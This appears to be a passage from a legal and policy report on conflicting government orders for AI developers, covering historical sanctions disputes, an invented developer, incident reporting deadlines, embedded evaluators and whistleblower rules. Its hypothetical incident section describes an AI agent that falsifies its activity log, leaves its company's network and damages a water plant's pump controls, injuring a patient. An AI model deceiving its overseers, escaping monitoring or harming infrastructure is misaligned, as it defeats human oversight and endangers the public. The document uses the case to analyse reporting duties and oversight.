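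Governments can agree by treaty whose authority takes priority, as many have done for income that two countries both want to tax. No treaty does this for frontier AI. For companies in general, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have agreed only on principles that ask them to consult each other and show restraint. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between governments, and only with their consent. A company that receives contradictory orders therefore usually ends up in a national court, often in one of the two countries that gave the orders.

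### Fruehauf's trailers for China

In December 1964 Fruehauf France agreed to supply trailers and other equipment to Berliet, France's largest truck maker. An American parent company owned two-thirds of Fruehauf France and controlled five of its eight board seats. In January 1965 the US Treasury learned that Berliet would send the equipment to China, which was under an American embargo, and ordered the parent to have the contract suspended. The embargo rules covered foreign companies under American control, so the parent and its officers could face criminal penalties if the subsidiary delivered the equipment.

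Fruehauf France asked Berliet to release it from the contract, but Berliet refused and threatened to sue. According to *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Quimbee's case summary for law students, Berliet accounted for 40 percent of the subsidiary's exports, the damages could exceed five million francs, and more than 600 employees would lose their jobs if the subsidiary collapsed. The subsidiary's president, Raoul Massardy, resigned.

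The French directors sued the American ones. A French commercial court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract, and the Paris appeal court upheld the decision in 1965. Both courts relied on abuse of rights, a French doctrine that lets judges overturn a majority's decision if it harms the company's own interests, and did not rank French law against American law. In the court's view, the American directors had acted only to avoid personal liability at home.

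The equipment went to China, and the Treasury imposed no penalty because it decided that the parent had not controlled the subsidiary while the administrator was in charge.

This solution worked because the subsidiary could make the trailers without its parent's help. A French court could presumably appoint an administrator for an AI developer's Paris office too. But if the model's weights were on servers in Virginia, the administrator could not deliver them.

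### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's government imposed martial law. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and stopped American exports of equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign manufacturers that used American technology under licence. The extension applied even to contracts these firms had signed before the first sanctions. The Commerce Department estimated that it affected about thirteen licensees and seven subsidiaries, according to *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983).

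European governments wanted the gas and the jobs. On 2 August, the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, told the House of Lords that he had forbidden four companies to comply with the embargo, which he called "repugnant in international law" (Hansard, 1982). One of the four was John Brown Engineering, which made turbines in Clydebank, a Scottish town where unemployment was close to 20 percent. Cockfield limited his orders to named companies to avoid escalating the dispute. On 12 August, the European Community (1982) called for the withdrawal of the sanctions.

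Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, was the first company to face both orders. It had a contract to supply 21 compressors using technology its parent had licensed to it in 1976. On 23 August the French government formally ordered it to complete and deliver them. The company held up the first shipment for three days while diplomats looked for a compromise, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. On 26 August it loaded three compressors onto a Soviet ship under the supervision of French police.

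Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked for an order barring Dresser France from all trade in American goods and technical data, and obtained it the same day. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) describes what happened next. Twelve days later the department limited the order to oil and gas equipment. It imposed similar orders on another French company and on Italian, British and German ones. *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1982) reported that the British company John Brown knew about the threat of US sanctions when six of its turbines left Glasgow on 9 September.

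Perlow reports that the US Commerce Secretary estimated the orders would cost four of the European companies between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years, and American companies about $600 million.

The courts did little to resolve the conflict. A federal court in Washington twice refused Dresser's request to suspend the order against it, without deciding whether the United States had authority over a French company. A court in The Hague did address that question in a case about another American-owned subsidiary, Sensor Nederland, which had refused to deliver equipment because of the embargo. It held that the United States could not justify the embargo as self-protection unless its national security or creditworthiness was at stake, and ordered Sensor to deliver. Appleton points out that a Dutch ruling does not bind American courts.

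The dispute ended through diplomacy. On 13 November 1982 Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced a "substantial agreement" with the Europeans to limit credit to the Soviet Union and make no new purchases of its gas while they studied alternatives. Three hours later, France said it was not a party to any such agreement. France had always argued that the sanctions were illegal and that the United States should drop them without getting anything in return.

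Dresser France and John Brown obeyed the governments of the countries where they had their factories, which wanted the sale to go ahead. The United States could only punish them afterwards by withholding American goods and technology. An American frontier developer usually keeps its weights in the United States, so if Washington forbade it to hand over a model that Brussels demanded, it would probably obey Washington.

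### Defences in American courts

A company that breaks American law because another government made it do so can plead foreign sovereign compulsion. In 1970 a federal court in Delaware accepted this defence from oil companies accused of boycotting a refiner, because Venezuela had forbidden them to supply it. The foreign government must have required the conduct, not merely permitted or encouraged it. The defence is much stronger for conduct inside that government's territory.

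Whether a company acted in good faith also matters. Dresser argued that it should not be punished for obeying the French order, because its employees faced civil and criminal penalties in France if they refused. The US government replied that the company had never tried to get out of the order and had encouraged France to issue it. No court ruled on the argument. Under the American Law Institute's 2018 summary, a judge may excuse a violation or reduce the penalty if the company was likely to face severe sanctions abroad and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. Because this is left to the judge, a developer cannot count on the defence.

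A company can also ask a court for comity, which means restraint out of respect for another country's law or interests. In *Hartford Fire*, the 1993 case about London reinsurers, the Supreme Court saw no reason for such restraint because the companies could have obeyed both countries' laws. The Court did not explain how a judge should choose when a company can't obey both. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether comity always requires such a conflict.

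Judges consider more factors when the dispute is about evidence. *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987) began with the crash of a French-made aircraft in Iowa. The manufacturers objected to producing documents held in France because French law made it a crime to hand over such evidence outside treaty channels. The Supreme Court held that American judges could still order production despite the French law. The judge should consider how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether it is available another way, and how much each country's interests would suffer.

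For an AI developer, the most useful part of this test is probably the chance to offer a substitute, such as a redacted evaluation report instead of the full test records. But American judges have often ordered parties to produce records despite foreign secrecy laws, particularly when the foreign government rarely enforces them. France obtained its first conviction under its law in 2007, when its highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer.

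An American court need not accept a foreign government's explanation of its own law. In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018), American buyers accused Chinese vitamin C exporters of fixing prices, and China's commerce ministry told the court that Chinese law had required the exporters to coordinate. An appeals court thought it had to accept any reasonable explanation from the ministry. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, saying that judges should give such a statement "respectful consideration" and ask how clear and well supported it is, what authority its author has, and whether it fits the government's earlier statements. China had told the World Trade Organization that it stopped administering vitamin C exports in 2002.

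The exporters still won. In 2021, after sixteen years of litigation, the appeals court re-examined Chinese law, found a true conflict and dismissed the case on comity grounds, which saved them from a judgment of about $147 million. A ruling that took that long would be little help to a developer that has to release or withhold a model within a month.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 offers a quicker procedure for one kind of conflict. It requires communications and cloud providers to give American investigators customer data under a valid warrant or order, even if the data is stored abroad. A provider has fourteen days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow the demand if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and that handing over the data would create a material risk of breaking a qualifying government's law. A government qualifies only if it has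 an agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers a similar right to object. Britain and Australia were the first to make such agreements.

The judge can grant the request only if disclosure would break the foreign law and the interests of justice favour the provider. To decide the second point, the judge weighs both governments' interests, the likely penalties, the customer's nationality and location, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence, and other ways of getting it. For countries without an agreement, the Act leaves the older, less predictable comity rules in place.

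A developer might be able to use this procedure if American police asked for a British user's chatbot conversations, but not to resist a demand for model weights, which are not customer data. These American doctrines protect a company only from American penalties, so they would not reduce a fine from the European Commission.

### Blocking statutes and the Bank Melli case

A government can also respond with a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to obey specified foreign laws or orders. In 1982, Lord Cockfield used one, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, which Parliament had passed in 1980 in response to American antitrust litigation over an alleged uranium cartel.

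A blocking statute gives a company a reason to refuse the foreign order and may strengthen its defence in a foreign court. But the company still faces the foreign penalty if it refuses, and risks another at home if it complies. The statute can help a company that wanted to refuse anyway, as John Brown probably did, but is much less welcome to one with more at stake in the foreign market.

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute*, a scholarly note, explains that the sanctions also restricted trade between those countries and companies with no American connection. The statute's annex lists foreign laws that EU companies may not obey. A company can recover losses caused by the application of a listed law. It can also ask the Commission for authorisation to comply if refusing would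 seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the statute in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Telekom, a German company, supplied phone and internet services to the Iranian bank's Hamburg branch. In November 2018 the United States put the bank back on a sanctions list, which exposed foreign companies to American penalties for dealing with it. Telekom cancelled the contracts early. It gave no reasons and had no authorisation from the Commission, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions*. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep providing the services until the ordinary notice period ended.

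Telekom had a strong motive to comply with the American sanctions, since its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The appeal court in Hamburg doubted that EU law gave such a company enough protection. Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20* explains that, in the court's view, the right to compensation did not fully offset the risk of economic loss. The Commission also granted authorisations sparingly, and the risk of a loss alone was not enough to get one.

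The Court of Justice held on 21 December 2021 that the ban on compliance applies even if no American agency has contacted the company. A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a listed law, it must prove that it had another reason. If it cannot, a national court can annul the termination.

The court must also assess proportionality by weighing the statute's aim of protecting the EU's legal order against the company's probable economic loss from keeping the contract. The company's failure to ask for authorisation counts against it in that assessment. Steptoe's *First Court of Justice judgment to interpret EU Blocking Statute* describes the judgment as more nuanced than the earlier opinion of the Court's Advocate General, an independent legal adviser. The judgment is fairer to companies like Telekom but makes the outcome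 harder to predict, because a company may not know whether its potential losses are large enough until a judge has assessed them.

The Blocking Statute would not currently settle a dispute over access to an AI model. Since a 2018 amendment, its annex has covered American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but not the general American export regulations. The Commission could propose to add an export rule on AI models. If the rule were added, a developer's Irish subsidiary would be in much the same position as Dresser France, but less able to deliver what Europe wanted, because the American parent would still hold the weights and would not be bound by the statute.

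### Chinese counterparts

China adopted several similar rules in 2021. In January, its commerce ministry issued rules that apply when a foreign law stops a Chinese company from doing normal business with companies in a third country. The Chinese company has thirty days to report the problem, and the ministry can order companies not to comply with the foreign law. A company can apply for an exemption, but if it complies with the foreign law without one, a Chinese company that loses money as a result can sue it.

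The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which followed in June, may be harder for foreign companies to avoid. Without requiring a prior order from the ministry, it forbids any organisation to implement another country's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets the victims sue. The State Council, China's cabinet, added implementing rules in March 2025. If an American developer's Shanghai subsidiary cut off Chinese customers because of a US order, those customers could argue that the subsidiary had broken this law. A US order covering every foreign national would be harder to describe as discrimination against China.

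China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer could therefore need Beijing's permission before sending its training records to the AI Office, much as an American developer might need a licence from Washington.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the American, European and Chinese approaches to AI as "fundamentally incompatible". This probably overstates the problem for developers, because a company can usually follow different rules in different markets. The paper also notes that amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 added AI provisions and extended its reach abroad. A broader law makes a true conflict more likely but doesn't create one by itself. True conflicts are most likely to come from specific rules, such as a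 ban on sending data abroad when a foreign regulator requires that data.

### A hypothetical: Brussels demands a model that Washington restricts

The following case is invented. Northlake, a California developer with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, sells access to its newest model in the EU. The AI Office is investigating whether the model can help people attack power grids. The Office uses its evaluation power under the AI Act to give Northlake thirty days to provide the Office's staff in Brussels with access to the model, including a copy of the weights. Northlake already has a letter from the US Commerce Department, similar to the one Anthropic received in June 2026. The letter requires a licence before any foreign person can have the model.

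The American order allows access with a licence, so the two governments' orders may not conflict yet. If Commerce grants the licence within thirty days, Northlake can obey both. If Commerce refuses or misses the deadline, Northlake will break American law by handing over the weights or the AI Act by withholding them.

Northlake's obvious first step is to apply for a licence, but American rules give the agencies up to 90 days to resolve an application or send it to the president. Northlake would need the AI Office to extend its deadline by at least two months, and the office can refuse. If Northlake misses the deadline, the maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, or €300 million. The actual fine should be much lower, because the Commission has to consider proportionality and can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. A prompt application would help Northlake on both points. It would also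 show that Northlake tried to escape the conflict, which the US government said Dresser had not done. Commerce might require the weights to stay on American servers, for example, and the AI Office might not accept that condition.

Northlake could offer narrower access by keeping the weights in California and letting the AI Office's staff send the model questions over the internet. The AI Act expressly allows this kind of access, and it may be enough to find out what the model can do. It is less useful for checking whether someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards.

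This option could still break American law, because it is unsettled whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June letter also raises a possible exception for widely disseminated software, although a model whose code and weights are secret may not qualify. If Northlake went ahead and a court decided it needed a licence, its managers could face up to twenty years in prison for a wilful violation, and the company could be fined $1 million for each one. Commerce could also restrict Northlake's future exports, as it did with the pipeline companies. Northlake should therefore ask Commerce to confirm in writing that remote questions are allowed.

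**Using testers whom American law permits.** If the AI Office appointed US citizens or permanent residents as its independent experts and they worked in Northlake's offices, the weights would not reach a foreign person. If they worked in Brussels instead, Northlake would have to send the weights abroad to a foreign institution.

The experts would then need to report what they found. A statement that the model failed a test is unlikely to need a licence, but a detailed method for attacking a power grid might count as controlled technology. Northlake could ask Commerce to clear the report before it left the country. A foreign government would then decide how much the AI Office could read about a danger to Europeans. The Office might accept that for one urgent test, but probably not as a regular arrangement.

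**Leaving the European market.** Northlake could stop selling the model in the EU. That would remove the basis for most future demands but would not clearly end the existing investigation, since the model was on sale when the AI Office made its request. The Commission could still fine Northlake for refusing access and collect the money from its European assets. Customers could sue over cancelled contracts. If the EU had added the American export rule to its Blocking Statute, withdrawing could break EU law. Northlake's Irish subsidiary would then have to show that it had cancelled the contracts for another reason or that keeping them would cause disproportionate losses, as Telekom had to.

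**Going to court.** In the United States, the export-control statute bars the usual lawsuit against an agency for acting unreasonably. Northlake could still argue that the letter violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave to Commerce. It could ask a judge to suspend the letter, but Dresser's experience suggests that the judge might refuse without deciding whether the letter was lawful. In Europe, Northlake could ask the EU's General Court to annul the AI Office's demand. Filing the case would not suspend the demand, so Northlake would also need an interim order. A win in either court would leave the other government's order in force, but Northlake could then comply with that order. It could hand over the weights if the US court ruled against Commerce, or keep them if the General Court ruled against the AI Office.

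Northlake's best course is probably to apply for the licence on the first day, tell both governments about the conflict, and propose testing by American experts while it waits. If the US letter forbids Northlake to disclose the restriction, it needs Commerce's permission before telling the AI Office. If the AI Office insists on receiving the weights and Commerce refuses a licence, Northlake would have to keep the weights in California and contest the European fine. A €300 million fine would hurt the company, but it would not expose its managers to prison.

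## What overlapping orders do to a safety team's work

Northlake's lawyers could argue for weeks about sending model weights to Brussels, but when a model does serious damage, the safety team has only days or hours to report it. Much of the pressure on the team comes from ordinary reporting duties like this, which have different triggers, deadlines and recipients.

### When an incident becomes reportable

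The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
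- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception is the only item on the list that doesn't require harm to have happened. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably be reportable in either state only if the agents had deceived their developer in this way.

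The EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The fixed deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025).

| | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it becomes aware of its model's involvement; a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough |
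| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |

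In New York, a company cannot delay its reporting deadline by putting off its conclusion, because the time limit starts once it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed a fifteen-day limit and reporting only definite incidents, before legislative leaders won the stricter rule. In California, a company that is still investigating could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident yet.

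### Northlake's incident

Suppose Northlake's engineers use its newest model as an agent for routine software repairs. The model is also on sale in Europe, California and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the engineers find that over the weekend the agent wrote false entries in its activity log and left the company's network. The safety team decides that this deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so the reporting periods in California and New York begin.

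At 9 a.m. on Tuesday a Belgian water company calls. The agent has permanently damaged the company's pump controls, and a nearby hospital has two days of water left. The EU Code's two-day deadline for "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure begins, and so does the 24-hour deadline in both states. On Friday the hospital's supply fails and a patient is injured. Northlake resolves the incident on 15 April.

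| Deadline | What Northlake must send | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March, 9 a.m. | Warning of danger to life (California and New York) | A suitable police or public-safety authority |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Incident report (New York) | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday 4 March | Initial report (EU Code) | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
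| Tuesday 16 March | Incident report (California) | Office of Emergency Services |
| Thursday 1 April | Intermediate report, if Northlake filed the first on 4 March (EU Code) | Same as the initial report |
| Monday 14 June | Final report (EU Code) | Same as the initial report |

If the team had judged the deception less serious on Monday, the first critical safety incident under state law would have been the patient's injury on Friday, and New York's deadline would have been Monday 8 March. The 24-hour duty covers only critical safety incidents, so it would not have applied on Tuesday, even though a hospital was about to run out of water. Northlake should warn the Belgian authorities whether or not that duty applies.

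The EU deadline also depends on whether the disruption was irreversible. If the pumps had stopped and then restarted, it might not have been, and Northlake would then have had five days under the rule for cyber breaches.

No federal statute requires a report, although the Super Intelligence Force has told laboratories to report incidents. Other European laws may add duties. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to warn of an actively exploited flaw within 24 hours, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. That could apply if attackers were exploiting the same flaw in software that Northlake sells. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats reports on high-risk AI systems as a separate duty from reports on models, so once the high-risk rules begin in December 2027, a similar accident could require a second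 report from the company that supplied the water plant's AI system.

### Where one report is enough

Northlake could send the same report to California and New York, because both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. If it sends the report on Thursday, it meets California's deadline with twelve days to spare. It still has to file with each state, because neither accepts a report filed with the other.

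New York has also copied California's provision for accepting a federal reporting standard in place of its own, but a developer that uses the federal standard must send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government. Federal guidance can qualify as well as a statute, so the Super Intelligence Force could help without waiting for Congress, if the states accepted its standard as strict enough.

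The European report needs more information. The initial version covers the victims, the chain of events, the model's role, Northlake's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Later versions add a root-cause analysis and related patterns, such as near misses. Northlake could use the first European report as its master document and add answers to the states' questions about internal use and why the event qualifies.

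However, sending the full document to every authority may be unwise. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but California can pass them to the federal government and New York to other government bodies. A report intended for emergency planners could reach the FTC or the Pentagon. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but California's law has no equivalent. A cautious lawyer would give each authority the same facts but include the fuller analysis only where the law requires it.

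Nobody outside government can yet judge how well the state systems work. California's first summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

### Conflicts inside the response team

Northlake's expert on the agent's monitoring system is Canadian. If the company has received a letter like the one that barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models, she can't work on the model without a licence. The team could lose a day finding a replacement. It could prepare a list of people allowed to work on each model, but export checks carry legal risks. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a US Justice Department claim that its checks had discriminated against non-citizens. The list would reveal less if it recorded only whether each person has permission,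 rather than their nationality.

Secrecy can cause a similar delay. Suppose a government tester had warned Northlake in January that the agent sometimes falsified its logs, but classified the finding. Only two employees, both with security clearances, would know about it, so their colleagues would spend Monday looking for an ordinary software fault. The cleared employees may be able to give an instruction, such as "disconnect the agent from suppliers' systems", without explaining why. Northlake would need to agree on that wording with the government when it received the finding, because there may be no time to do so during an incident.

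The same finding creates a legal problem in Europe. The Code allows companies to redact a model's main safety report when national-security laws require it, but for incident reports it mentions only redactions needed to comply with EU law. A signatory that omits a fact from an incident report because the US government classified it therefore has no express exception. However, the Code asks for information only to the best of the company's knowledge and allows late reports in exceptional circumstances.

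In the United States, whether a state reporting duty still applies depends on the form of the secrecy demand. If the FBI only asks Northlake to stay silent until Friday, New York's Thursday deadline still applies. A valid federal law forbidding disclosure would override the state duty. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might therefore cancel a duty to tell California about an incident, even though Congress had never voted to preempt the state law.

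Deletion rules can also conflict with duties to keep records. The Code requires companies to keep incident records for at least five years, subject to other EU law. A Belgian user whose messages appear in the agent's logs may ask Northlake to erase them under the GDPR. EU privacy law has exceptions for legal duties under European law and for legal claims, but an American preservation order is not a European legal duty. OpenAI faced such a conflict in May 2025, when a US judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered it to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order went against its privacy promises to users. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September.

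Northlake could reduce the conflict by keeping a sealed copy of the relevant logs, removing names that investigators don't need, and letting normal deletion continue elsewhere. It has to prepare for this before anything goes wrong because, as the Code's drafters noted, useful evidence may be overwritten before a company learns of an incident.

The hardest choice may be whether to stop the agent. Belgian police want Northlake to shut down every copy, while the FBI wants one left running to see which other systems it has reached. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in a 2012 guide to computer security incidents against letting an attack continue in order to observe it, because the attacker may do more damage and the organisation may be liable for it. That advice concerned human attackers, but the same danger exists with an agent that has already damaged a water plant. Northlake should first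 cut the agent's outside connections, then save its state for the FBI. Investigators could no longer watch it in the outside world, but they could rerun it in an isolated copy of the network.

### Government testers

Much of what Northlake knows about its model may come from outsiders. The first US testing agreements, which CAISI's predecessor signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release. CSIS says the agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026 cover both capabilities and national-security implications. CAISI cannot use its findings to stop a release.

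The UK AI Security Institute has sometimes obtained unusually deep access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the institute versions of its systems with some safeguards removed, and non-public details of its safeguards. The institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in protections against biological misuse. CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which the company said it fixed within one business day. These are the company's own accounts, but they suggest that voluntary testing can find real problems when the developer wants to fix them.

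Voluntary testing works less well when a developer disagrees with the result, because the tester has no enforcement power of its own. A favourable result also doesn't bind anyone else, so the AI Office can order its own evaluation of a model that CAISI or the British institute has already tested.

### What happened to the embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with ongoing access to its models and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let in such evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

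The best argument for embedded evaluators is that dangerous behaviour can appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model. It argues that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Final tests also reveal little about how a company monitors its models or responds to warning signs. Apollo stands to gain work from this argument, but the order of events at Hugging Face supports it. In Northlake's case, an outsider who tested only the released model would never see the agent's false log entries.

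Anthropic has announced more than OpenAI. It first named Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It listed SecureBio as another evaluator.

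OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen access.

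The main dispute has been over what evaluators can publish. Amodei had promised that they could publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

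The companies are reasonably concerned that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor, and they discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But there are few qualified evaluators, so such a ban would make it harder to compare companies. Readers may also need the confidential technical details to judge a risk.

No law specifies whom these evaluators answer to. The developer chooses them, grants their access and can presumably end it, subject to the contract. They owe professional loyalty to their own organisations, and publishing their findings makes them partly accountable to the public. Unlike some employees of aircraft manufacturers, they do not act for a regulator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings do not affect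 the company's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators check specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly on them. For example, if Northlake claimed that its monitors cover every internal agent, an evaluator could test that claim and publish the result without revealing how the monitors work.

Northlake's incident would show the weakness of this position. Suppose an embedded evaluator sees the false log entries on Monday and thinks the company is wrong not to report them. She has no legal duty to tell New York or the AI Office. California and New York accept incident reports from members of the public, so she could file one herself if her contract allowed it. California bans contracts that silence safety staff, but the ban protects employees and probably doesn't cover an evaluator who works for someone else.

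According to CSIS, early versions of New York's law and a July 2025 version of California's would have required outside evaluation, but the legislatures removed those requirements. Developers there only have to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators. The audits due in Illinois from 2028 will have a legal basis that the September pledges lack.

### Late notice to a foreign government

OpenAI was slow to tell a foreign government about access to its Medicare portal. The access took place in June 2026, and the company knew about it in August but did not notify the government until 10 September. The dates alone do not explain the delay. A hearing followed in October.

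Even if OpenAI found out on the last day of August, it took ten days to tell the government. That is longer than the 72 hours allowed by New York's rule, which was not yet in force, and the five days the Code allows for a serious cyber breach. But neither rule would necessarily have helped the government concerned. Under the California and New York laws, ordinary reports go to state offices, and under the Code they go to the AI Office and national authorities in Europe. The state laws require a warning to another suitable authority only when there is an imminent danger to life.

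A developer could meet every deadline in California, New York and the EU without telling a government outside Europe that its system was affected. New York's office has broad discretion to pass reports to other government bodies, possibly including foreign ones, but California's law lists only state and federal recipients. The deadlines also don't cover the period between June and August, because they all start when the company learns something. Better monitoring would have done more to reduce that gap than a shorter deadline.

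### Channels for whistleblowers

If Northlake's managers decide not to report, an employee may want to report instead. California gives the strongest specific protection of the three. A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, and may not use contracts to stop them from reporting. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

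Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The person who raises a concern receives monthly updates, and directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them.

These rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns about the water plant from a customer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The rules also cover only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. An employee who went to the AI Office or an embedded evaluator could not count on their protection.

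The final RAISE Act dropped its whistleblower provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's general labour law still protects many employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct, but developers there have no AI-specific duty to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

In the EU, the Code lists a ban on retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture, alongside staff surveys and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy. The Code's chairs thought existing legal protection was too limited and asked the AI Office to open its own reporting channel, which the office did in November 2025. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. This may do little to help an engineer in San Francisco, whose employer could dismiss her under American law before any European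 authority acted.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Embedded evaluators depend on staff talking to them, so developers should write down what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

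### Procedures a team can adopt

Northlake should decide before an incident who makes the final decision when instructions conflict. The Code already expects signatories to assign responsibility for incident response to senior executives, and to give risk monitoring to someone who doesn't also run research or products. New York requires large developers to name a main contact and two substitutes. These requirements show that regulators value clear responsibility, but they are not evidence that it improves decisions. June's export order suggests that at least one deputy should be a US citizen or permanent resident, and at least one should have a security clearance.

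The decision-maker needs a record of each conflict: who gave the instruction, under what power, by what deadline, what it conflicted with, and what the company did. Signatories to the Code must already be able to show the AI Office the key decisions in their risk management. Good records may also reduce a penalty. For example, a dated request for an exemption would have strengthened Dresser's defence in the pipeline dispute. But the FTC or a court may later demand the record, so staff should write it as a factual log and keep requests for legal advice separate.

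When two orders conflict, Northlake should tell both authorities at once, giving them the same description of the problem and a proposed temporary solution. If one order is secret, Northlake should first ask the issuing authority for permission to disclose that a restriction exists. The US military has a comparable procedure for officers who serve under federal and state command at the same time. Support for using this procedure at AI companies is mostly indirect, based on the fact that an authority can't help with a conflict it doesn't know about. The Medicare case is another reason to keep a contact list for governments whose systems a model might affect, including those with no power over the developer.

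While the authorities decide, the model should go into a safe holding state that the team has designed and practised in advance. Northlake's agent would have no outside connections and take no new tasks, the team would keep a sealed copy of the model and logs, and only staff permitted by every current order would have access. This would satisfy the Belgian demand to stop the damage and preserve most of what the FBI needs. The best evidence for preparing such a state is Anthropic's shutdown of two models for all customers in June, because a developer with several tested levels of restriction could have kept more of its service running. Those levels matter because shutting down a model can also be dangerous, for example if a hospital relies on it. Northlake would need to identify such customers before it turns anything off.

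## Two authorities over one officer or one act in military and nuclear practice

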